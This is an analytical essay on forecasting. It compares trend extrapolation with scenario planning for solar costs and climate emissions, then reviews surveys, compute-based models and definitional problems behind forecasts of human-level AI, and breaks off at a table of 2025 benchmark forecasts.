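The 10% trend in the table is for modules alone, so it isn't exactly comparable with whole systems. It also underestimated how fast costs would fall, but it was much closer than any of the scenarios. Way and colleagues mention a real forecast of this kind, published in 2010, which used Wright's law to give a single figure for solar costs in 2020. This point forecast, the crudest of the three methods, was far more accurate than any of the thousands of scenarios from the IEA and the climate modellers.

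Projected solar costs were too high even when Way and colleagues plotted only the scenarios with the strictest climate policies and the fastest technical progress, which should have had the steepest falls. Modellers can answer that they call their results "projections" because they don't mean them as forecasts, and that a scenario with weak climate policy isn't wrong about solar if governments then adopt stronger policy. This doesn't explain the errors in the strict-policy scenarios. The same models did better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

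### Why all the scenarios missed together

Many of the models already contained Wright's law. The problems came from limits that modellers added to it, including a floor cost below which solar could never fall and a cap on how fast the world could install panels.

Modellers imposed these limits to stop solar from growing unrealistically fast. In many of the models, the simulated investors know the future perfectly, so if solar will become very cheap once enough of it exists, they build it faster than real factories or electricity grids could manage. But nobody knew where the real limits were. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for floor costs, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below them.

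Every such limit biases the results towards higher costs and less solar. A high cost floor leads the model to install less solar, and costs then fall more slowly because there is less experience. The 2,905 scenarios differed in many other ways, including their climate policies, but this variation could not correct an error they all shared. Shell's planners made the same kind of mistake in 1998, when both of their scenarios assumed that globalisation would advance.

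Wack's habit of asking what would have to be true for a scenario to happen might have exposed the problem. Costs had fallen by about 10% a year for three decades. For them to fall by only 2.6% a year, the decline would have had to slow by about three quarters just as production was booming, which should have required an explanation.

Way and colleagues wrote three scenarios that differ in how fast the world moves away from fossil fuels, and used Wright's law to give a probability distribution for costs in each. They estimated that a rapid transition would be trillions of dollars cheaper than staying with fossil fuels, even without counting the damage from climate change. Their approach sensibly uses scenarios for what people might choose to do and forecasts for what those choices would probably cost.

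The tests make the cost forecasts look slightly more accurate than they should, because Way and colleagues used the number of panels that people later installed, which a real forecaster wouldn't have known. The advantage is probably small, since the calendar-time rule doesn't need that number and does about as well in tests on past data.

### Experts against models

Asking experts is the usual alternative to extending a trend. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They used Wright's law and Moore's law to make forecasts starting from various past years, then checked both these and the experts' forecasts against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost more often, and their medians were closer to it.

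The experts also gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did, even though they had been less accurate. This fits a wider pattern in which actual costs and performance fall outside experts' ranges too often, as Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*.

The models performed best, but their forecasts were still poor. Every method underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector. Such a change would affect all six technologies at once, so the results are closer to one test of the methods than to six. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers caution that they studied one period and a group of related technologies.

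Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

### Technologies that don't get cheaper

Solar is close to ideal for this kind of forecasting. Factories make panels in huge numbers, which gives engineers many chances to improve them. A watt of capacity in 1980 is also comparable to a watt today, whereas television sets are harder to forecast because a modern one is a much better product than an old one. Meng and colleagues found that the models forecast lower costs in 2030 for more modular technologies, which are built from many small identical units, than for less modular ones.

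Unlike solar power, the great majority of technologies have stayed at roughly the same cost after inflation, according to Way and colleagues. Coal costs about what it did 140 years ago, and carbon capture hasn't become any cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Nuclear power has become more expensive.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs hadn't clearly fallen. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but it means they didn't test the hardest question, which is whether a technology's costs will fall at all. A forecaster in the late 1950s would have had to guess whether solar or nuclear power would get cheaper.

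With a record of five past changes instead of 33, the expected squared error of the 2030 forecast would be about three times as large. The method needs a past record to extend, so it can't predict when a technology that doesn't exist yet will arrive. Even a successful trend eventually slows, because sales of a new technology level off once most buyers have it, which gives the trend an S shape. In an Oxford thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) finds biases in the standard ways of estimating these curves.

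### Forty scenarios and no probabilities

Greenhouse gas emissions depend on technology costs, but also on population, economic growth and politics, none of which has changed as steadily as the cost of solar power. In 2000 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of emissions up to 2100. The scenarios fall into four families that differ in whether the world becomes more global or more regional, and whether it prioritizes economic growth or social and environmental goals. The IPCC called scenarios "neither predictions nor forecasts" and gave them no probabilities.

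The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to emissions scenarios without probabilities. He argued that people who have to decide how to respond to climate change need to know how likely the bad outcomes are, and that if experts don't tell them, they will make their own, less informed estimates (summarised in Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008, *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*).

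Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that social systems are fundamentally different from natural ones. They argued that assigning probabilities to social futures replaces real ignorance with made-up expert opinion. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they wanted researchers to study all the possible outcomes rather than guess which was most likely. Schneider was unconvinced, because natural scientists also have to give probabilities for things that nobody can measure.

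Schneider's prediction about users came true almost at once. In 2001 the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely so they could give probabilities for future warming. Equal weighting is not as neutral as it sounds. If a scenario team writes ten versions of a high-growth world and five of a low-growth one, equal weights make high growth twice as likely, even though nobody judged that it was.

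Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that emissions in 2100 depend on decisions people haven't made yet, and that a frightening forecast might change those decisions. This is a good reason to distrust a precise probability for any one path, but it does much less to justify refusing to say that some paths are very unlikely.

As a compromise, van Vuuren and his co-authors estimated ranges for factors such as income growth within each storyline, but left users to judge how likely each storyline was. They then ran an energy model 750 times. In those runs, total emissions over the century without climate policy ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon.

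### Deciding without agreed probabilities

A different answer is that decision makers may not need the probabilities. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between making a prediction and then acting on it, and starting with a policy and asking what would make it fail. In the second approach, analysts test a policy against many scenarios and identify the ones in which it does badly. They can then look for cheap ways to protect against those scenarios.

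Analysts consider probabilities at the end. In one study that Lempert and colleagues describe, they calculated how likely severe climate damage and a highly variable climate would have to be before another strategy became better than their robust one. The haulage company's 20% threshold for converting its depot works the same way, since people who disagree about the exact chance of driverless lorries may still agree on whether it is above or below 20%.

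This approach helps a lot when the answer is clearly on one side, and much less when it is close. It still requires judgement, as Lempert and colleagues admit, because somebody chooses the models, ranges and policies to test. They think predicting first is probably better when scientists understand a problem well or when there are few ways to hedge. If every scenario in the test has solar costs that are too high, a policy can look robust and still be a poor choice.

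### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The trouble with leaving out probabilities became clearest with a later scenario called RCP8.5, named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches in 2100. It was at the high end of the baselines, which are scenarios without climate policy. But many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", as if the world were heading there unless governments acted.

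This is understandable, because "no climate policy" sounds like "carrying on as we are", and the scenario came with no note that other scenarios without climate policy had much lower emissions. A high-emissions scenario is also convenient for climate modellers, because strong warming is easier to tell apart from natural variation.

In 2020 the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, among others, questioned how plausible the most extreme scenarios were. Hoodline's *Scientists Kill Doomsday Climate Scenario as Washington Sweats the Fallout* (2026) reports that climate scientists were warning by then that people often misused RCP8.5, and traces the later decision to drop the scenario to this debate.

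### The scenarios that replaced it

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven scenarios for the current round of climate modelling. They range from the highest emissions the team considers plausible, in a world that rolls back its climate policies, to the lowest it considers plausible. The team expects warming in 2100 of between about 1.5°C and almost 3.5°C above late 19th-century levels.

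The top scenario is lower than before. The team judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, had become implausible because of new climate policies, recent emissions and the falling cost of renewables, including solar power, which became cheap in a way the modellers had failed to foresee. The bottom of the range also moved, because emissions in the 2020s have been too high for many of the old low scenarios. According to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected.

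Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) report in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the US president responded to the dropping of that emissions scenario by posting that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had said since 2000 that scenarios weren't predictions, but people had called RCP8.5 "business as usual" for years, so dropping it looked like admitting to a failed forecast.

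Climate policy and technology account for only part of the difference in 2100 warming between RCP8.5 and the new medium scenario, which is about 1.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues think the average of the old baselines, about 3.5°C, is a fairer guide to where the world had been heading. By that comparison, progress has reduced expected warming by about 0.7°C, and the other 1°C was never likely.

The new scenarios still have no probabilities. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and their co-authors say that producing them takes subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share. But they define a plausible scenario as one whose likelihood isn't negligible, and they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. These are rough probability judgements, which is more than users got in 2000. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2026) go further in *Climate scenarios with probabilities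 via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation*, proposing two ways to assign probabilities to climate scenarios. One converts economists' estimates of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide into probabilities for future policies, after adjusting for the fact that governments usually do less than economists recommend.

The seven scenarios in the new set also share the assumption that climate change does no damage to the economies and societies that produce the emissions. The team acknowledges this and adds that it matters most in the high-emissions scenarios, where the damage would be greatest.

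## Dates for human-level AI from surveys and computing trends

Forecasters of solar costs could extend decades of past prices. Human-level AI has no such record, so people who want a date for its arrival either survey AI researchers or extend trends in computing power to the amount they think it will need. Vipul Naik argued in 2014 that AI was too uncertain for numerical forecasts to be the main tool. Enough time has passed to check parts of his argument.

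### Naik's case for scenarios

People who expected AI within a few decades usually cited Moore's law. Naik replied that even short-term progress in hardware was uncertain, and that the law seemed about to fail after holding for some 50 years. AI also depends on software, which adds more uncertainty. If hardware and software could each turn out ten times better or worse than expected, the two together could be anywhere from a hundred times better to a hundred times worse.

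Informed people have disagreed widely about when advanced AI will arrive. In a 2009 conversation that Naik quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it obvious that within one to ten decades people would build an AI able to improve itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought "a few thousand years" more reasonable, a forecast too far from Yudkowsky's for one plan to suit both.

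Naik didn't expect a survey of experts to settle the matter. Tetlock's research had found little value in experts' unaided judgement, and many respondents would be estimating something they had never thought through. Asking them for a detailed scenario would at least make them work out how one development leads to another. Naik admitted that they might "fall into their own make-believe world", and Tetlock's experts did something similar when they imagined the break-up of Canada.

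Since nobody can wait a century to check a scenario, Naik proposed working in steps of 10 to 15 years. Planners would write scenarios for the first step, then a new set starting from each of those, and so on. Writing three scenarios from each starting point would give 27 paths after three steps. Some paths would merge, because slow progress followed by fast progress can lead to the same result as the reverse.

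Naik also pointed out that fields such as climate research, energy and transport planning rely more on scenarios as they look further ahead. This popularity doesn't show that scenarios work, and thousands of them missed the fall in solar costs. Naik conceded that people may prefer scenarios because they are afraid of being proved wrong, but replied that forecasters are fallible humans, so a method that suits them is still better.

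A commenter called jbash asked why anyone wouldn't use both scenarios and numerical forecasts, and found Naik more convincing against numbers than in favour of scenarios. The commenter added that neither method might work, in which case using neither would at least avoid a false feeling of understanding. Naik had already partly accepted the case for using both, since the post recommends recording numerical forecasts for the near and medium term while putting most of the effort into scenarios. Another commenter, Lalartu, suggested asking more specifically when computers would become better AI developers than humans.

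In 2014, Naik knew of no formal scenario analysis of human-level AI, so there is no set of scenarios from that time to compare with what happened over the next twelve years. Only the numerical forecasts have much of a track record.

### What AI researchers expect

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom reported a survey of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

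AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run a larger series of surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2022, 738 researchers who had recently published at two leading AI conferences took part, a response rate of 17%. In 2023, the team invited authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

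The survey covered two milestones: high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers without human help, and full automation of labour, when they can do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and concern what is feasible, not what employers adopt.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. People usually quote this year as the survey's median, although it isn't the middle respondent's date.

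The latest round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives its main results.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

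The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The change in the sample doesn't seem to explain the larger shift, because in 2023 researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the other respondents.

Forecasters should update their forecasts when they get new information, so a shift of 13 years isn't necessarily a fault. But a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now. The date for every task has become earlier in each round, which suggests that respondents were reacting too slowly. This is not strong evidence, because there have been only three changes and different people answered each time.

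These surveys can also look more precise than they are. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had more respondents, so it estimated the average opinion more exactly, but the respondents agreed with each other no more than before. The average curve gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, but individual answers varied enormously. AI Impacts' later reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends showing that range along with the average.

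The sample may miss some of the best-informed people. Portfolio.hu reports that only 10% of those invited to the 2024 round responded, leaving 1,580 people in the analysis. The survey team thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team samples from.

### What a change of wording does

Half of the respondents in 2023 got fixed probabilities and supplied the years, for example the number of years until they would give high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance. The other half got fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The 50% date was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year change in the forecast between the two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

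The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks.

Grace and colleagues don't know why two similar questions got such different answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing such a difficult case may have led them to give later dates. The reanalysis suggests combining the two questions, with moderate confidence that this would be an improvement. That would produce a single date but wouldn't explain the difference.

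Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered during their careers. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years, which is fairly close to the 24 years from the question about tasks but far below the 93 years from the question about occupations.

The survey supports Naik's complaint about false precision. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. Grace and colleagues cite this figure as a sign that the survey didn't mainly attract people with an ideological interest in the subject. But most of the dates therefore came from people who hadn't studied the question in depth. The team also accepts that the wording of the questions affected answers so much that even the averages are doubtful. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person,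 but not an error that the wording causes in everyone.

### A famous problem solved 28 years early

Most of the survey's main forecast dates are still in the future, but one of its milestones has already been reached. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in the December 2024 round, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize.

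In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Todd dates the first AI solution of a Millennium problem earlier, to September 2026.

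The researchers had expected a solution in about thirty years, but it came in about two. Even under Mullins's generous 30% rule for timing errors, their forecast would have counted as a success only if the solution had come after about 2045. The researchers may also have misjudged which abilities would come first. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem.

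An early arrival doesn't refute a probability distribution, since something has to happen in the early part of the range occasionally. But other forecasters also expected a longer wait, even when they answered later:

- The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.
- On the forecasting platform Metaculus, 230 people together gave a 38% chance in late 2025 to isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020).
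- On a stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median was December 2035, but only 17 people had made a forecast.
- Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which earns a very poor Brier score of about 1.73.

Todd had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Few people predicted the progress in mathematics, but Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

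Even this milestone is not clear-cut. The stricter Metaculus question requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end. That proof therefore might not count.

Naik was right to distrust the numbers, but these failures don't show that scenarios would have done better. Planners who thought the solution was thirty years away probably wouldn't have written a scenario in which it arrived in two years.

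### Cotra's calculation

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried in 2020 to calculate a date instead of asking for one. Her target was "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an explanation by the blogger Scott Alexander, and his later review describe the method. In outline it goes like this:

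1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a neural network that does as much.
3. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that requirement.
4. Estimate how quickly AI companies will be able to afford more computation, from their spending and the falling price of chips.
5. Find the year in which the computation they can afford reaches the requirement.

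Nobody knew how much computation human-level AI would take, so Cotra made several guesses, which she called biological anchors, and took a weighted average. One anchor was all the computation that animal brains had done during evolution. Others depended on whether an AI would need to learn to plan over seconds or over much longer periods. The median date was about 2053.

Alexander returned to the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relied on John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Crox compared that version's assumptions with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The figures below show how many times larger each quantity becomes in a year. The assumed growth in computation is the total divided by 1.3.

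| | Assumed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Computation used in training | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Both together | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation. That is impressive, since they more or less predicted the huge amount of data centre construction that followed. They ignored the possibility that companies might also train their models for longer, which made their forecasts somewhat less accurate, but their largest error by far was in algorithms.

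### How one growth rate moves the date

Suppose that human-level AI needs a million times more effective computation than today's systems have, where "effective" means after counting better algorithms. Suppose also that everything except algorithms improves 2.5 times a year. If algorithms improve $a$ times a year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln(1{,}000{,}000)}{\ln(2.5 \times a)}.$$

With $a = 1.3$ the wait is 11.7 years, and with $a = 3$ it is 6.9 years. Both cases assume the same gap, spending and chips, so the difference of almost five years comes from one growth rate. The same problem arose with Farmer and Lafond's hypothetical rival to solar power.

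If the gap were ten million instead of one million, the wait would be only about two years longer at the slow rate and about one year longer at the fast rate. This is why Cotra's odd anchors had so little effect. Alexander found that removing all but the most plausible one barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. But that may have been luck, and a millionfold error would have changed the result a great deal.

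Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She then lowered the rate because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities of transformative AI. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary by a factor of ten depending on the task. Progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and matching the 2012 system was an easy task.

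Cotra's adjustment went in the wrong direction, but leaving it out would have solved only part of the problem. With 1.7 in the example above, the wait is still about 9.5 years. She had written that this was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

The model's forecast was also overconfident, with less than a 10% chance assigned to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified a likely cause: the model used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. In effect, part of a probability forecast rested on point forecasts. If Cotra had given a range for each growth rate, the final range of dates would have been wider, and she might have noticed how much the dates depended on algorithms.

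Alexander concludes that one bad estimate can ruin a project that gets almost everything else right. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten offers a less flattering explanation, that social pressure may have roughly decided which date would sound reasonable. With a better figure for algorithms, some other input might then have changed to keep the date where it was. The commenter doesn't accuse anyone of deliberate deception and doesn't know which explanation is right.

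With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030. Alexander compares this corrected date with what people currently expect, which makes the method look better but doesn't test the date against an event. Epoch AI's measurements of what happened do test the model's inputs.

Grace and colleagues list other models with very different median dates, including 2064 for one based on copying a human brain in software and after 3000 for one based on counting the insights researchers still need. The choice of model could therefore matter even more than the choice of growth rate.

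Still, Cotra's approach has an important advantage over a survey. When her date began to look wrong, other people could find the faulty input, replace it and see what changed. They can't do that with the 2054 date for solving a famous mathematics problem, because the thousand people surveyed didn't have to show their reasoning.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* favours an approach closer to Naik's. It describes an earlier report that focused on a flowchart of possible pathways and how to respond to different events. Such a chart can still be useful when a predicted date is wrong, as long as it includes the pathway that actually occurs.

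### The argument from causal density

Together, Naik's points about uncertainty and Manzi's idea of causal density suggest a broader argument against dates for human-level AI:

1. The date depends on many causes that affect one another, including chips, electricity, investment, research ideas, regulation and war.
2. When many causes interact, a pattern found in one setting often fails in another, as it did in the police experiments on arrest.
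3. In AI the setting itself changes within a few years, so patterns can go out of date before anyone has tested a long-range forecast based on them.
4. Forecasting the date requires some pattern to hold until human-level AI arrives.
5. Dates for human-level AI are therefore unreliable, and planners should use scenarios.

The history of Cotra's model supports much of this. A pattern from image recognition between 2012 and 2019 didn't hold for the large language models of the following years, which made the model's forecast date less accurate.

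But the advice to use scenarios doesn't follow from the rest of the argument. People who write scenarios face the same interacting causes, and if they misunderstand those causes, all their scenarios can be wrong. To support the advice, someone would have to show that scenarios are less prone to this problem, or that they lead to better plans even when they are equally prone to it.

### Many causes can produce a smooth trend

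The weakest premise is that patterns usually fail when causes interact. A total can be much more regular than its parts, as with yearly deaths and the cost of solar panels.

Trends in AI have been similarly regular. The number of chips a company buys depends on its investors, rivals, suppliers and the local electricity grid, but Cotra predicted the growth in spending fairly well. Alexander counts only two real changes in growth rate among the trends he considers. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of tasks that AI systems could complete began to grow faster around 2024.

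Progress on ordinary work also looks gradual. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI mostly improves continuously across many tasks, rather than suddenly mastering small groups of them. The study used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most such tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

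One plausible reason for this smoothness is that the causes can replace one another. If chips are scarce, companies have more reason to improve their algorithms, and if one research method stops working, money and people move to another. Interaction between causes can therefore make the total steadier, which is the opposite of the argument's premise.

This reply refutes the claim that nothing about AI's future can be forecast, but it gives less support to any particular date for human-level AI. Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that language models could attempt, and a smooth curve for those tasks doesn't show when machines will be able to do everything else. Forecasting a date also requires agreement on what human-level AI is and which point on the curve counts as reaching it.

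### What counts as arrival

In an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, about 22% said artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and about 4% said it was impossible. The survey, described in Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. The sample was small, but forecasts of when AGI will arrive are very hard to score if researchers disagree about whether it already has.

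The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, uses a much stricter definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panel members forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. This gives the question a definite answer, although it depends partly on the panel's opinion.

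Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The condition is easy to miss. Counting the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century, the experts gave only about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their even-odds date was somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines medians that may come from different people.)

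Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI much sooner, within one to four years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction. The report itself defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Alexander's forecast, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, is between those of these two groups. The table includes older figures from AI Impacts and from Metaculus, the latter as reported by Grace and colleagues.

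| Who and when | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | AGI, as the platform defines it | Median 2031 |
| Some AI company leaders, early 2026 | AGI | Within one to four years |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
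| Panel of experts, spring 2026 | AGI by the strict definition above | Median 2050 if before 2100 |
| Panel of superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047 if before 2100 |

Different definitions explain some of this spread. But Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often disagree. They also find it significant that surveys, prediction markets and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates. These three shifts are not independent evidence, because the same advances in AI influenced all of them and forecasters read each other's work.

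Some statements by company leaders can't be scored because they include neither a predicted event nor a date. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, hinted in September 2026 that the company's Astra model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 477* (2026) that "we're in the early stages of the singularity".

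Which date matters also depends on the planner. Alexander gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. A labour ministry may care most about when AI is doing the jobs, and a security agency about when it becomes able to do them.

### The unknown threshold

Even with an agreed definition of human-level AI, forecasters need to know what measurable level of performance would meet it. Many now use the task time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used it to estimate when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon this would require, or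 whether any finite one would be enough.

Cotra's anchors were an attempt to solve the same problem. Even a perfectly smooth trend in computing can't give a date for human-level AI if nobody knows how much computing it requires. Forecasters usually learn such thresholds only after technology has passed them, and human-level AI won't arrive enough times for them to improve with practice.

### When AI speeds up AI research

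The trends in Cotra's model come mostly from a time when humans did nearly all AI research. If AI systems do more of it, progress could speed up, producing better systems that speed it up further. For example, if the millionfold gap were closing at the faster of the two rates and that rate doubled after three years, the remaining 3.9 years of work would take a little under two, and the total wait would fall from 6.9 years to 4.9.

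Nobody knows how large this effect will be. Davidson's version of the model allowed for it, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. Alexander calls it one of the biggest blank spots in his forecast. Faster research might soon run out of computing power for experiments, or it might accelerate dramatically.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that two years would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Giving only a single date would leave out this important disagreement among skilled forecasters.

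METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast of an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to 2027. Lalartu had suggested a similar milestone to Naik twelve years earlier.

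Feedback of this kind is the best remaining reason to think that fast change makes dates for AI unreliable, because a trend can average out many separate causes but not a change that affects all of them at once. The error can go in either direction. Alexander criticises people who treat uncertainty as a reason to assume that nothing unusual will happen soon, since Cotra's uncertain forecast put progress too late.

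### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a monsoon forecast, a forecast of human-level AI can affect when the predicted event happens. If an early date is widely believed, investors may speed up progress by funding more data centres, or governments may slow it by restricting AI companies. Sarma and colleagues list this problem among the limits of AI forecasting. Grübler and Nakicenovic similarly argue that a frightening emissions forecast could change emissions.

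Forecasters usually deal with this by adding a condition. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey's question about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown when they gave their 2027 date. A date with such a condition is a forecast within one scenario and gives little information about how likely that scenario is. Readers tend to forget conditions, as they did with the 1935 forecast of the American population.

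A slowdown is a real possibility. Insider.gr reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told staff he was open to slowing the company's development, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly called for slower development. If companies or governments do slow development and 2027 passes without an AI that can replace human researchers, the missed date alone wouldn't show whether the forecasters were wrong about the technology or people listened to the warning.

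## One-year and two-year forecasts of AI benchmarks and revenue

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to learn from than forecasts of human-level AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems, and someone who forecasts a score for the end of next year can soon find out how far off they were. Human-level AI is vaguely defined and may be decades away. When a predicted date for it turns out wrong, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the definition, the length of the forecast or something about AI that makes its progress unpredictable over any period.

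### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, asked people to forecast five benchmark scores for the end of that year, along with several measures of AI's wider effects. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts of the 421 respondents with what happened.

| Measure | What it covers | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
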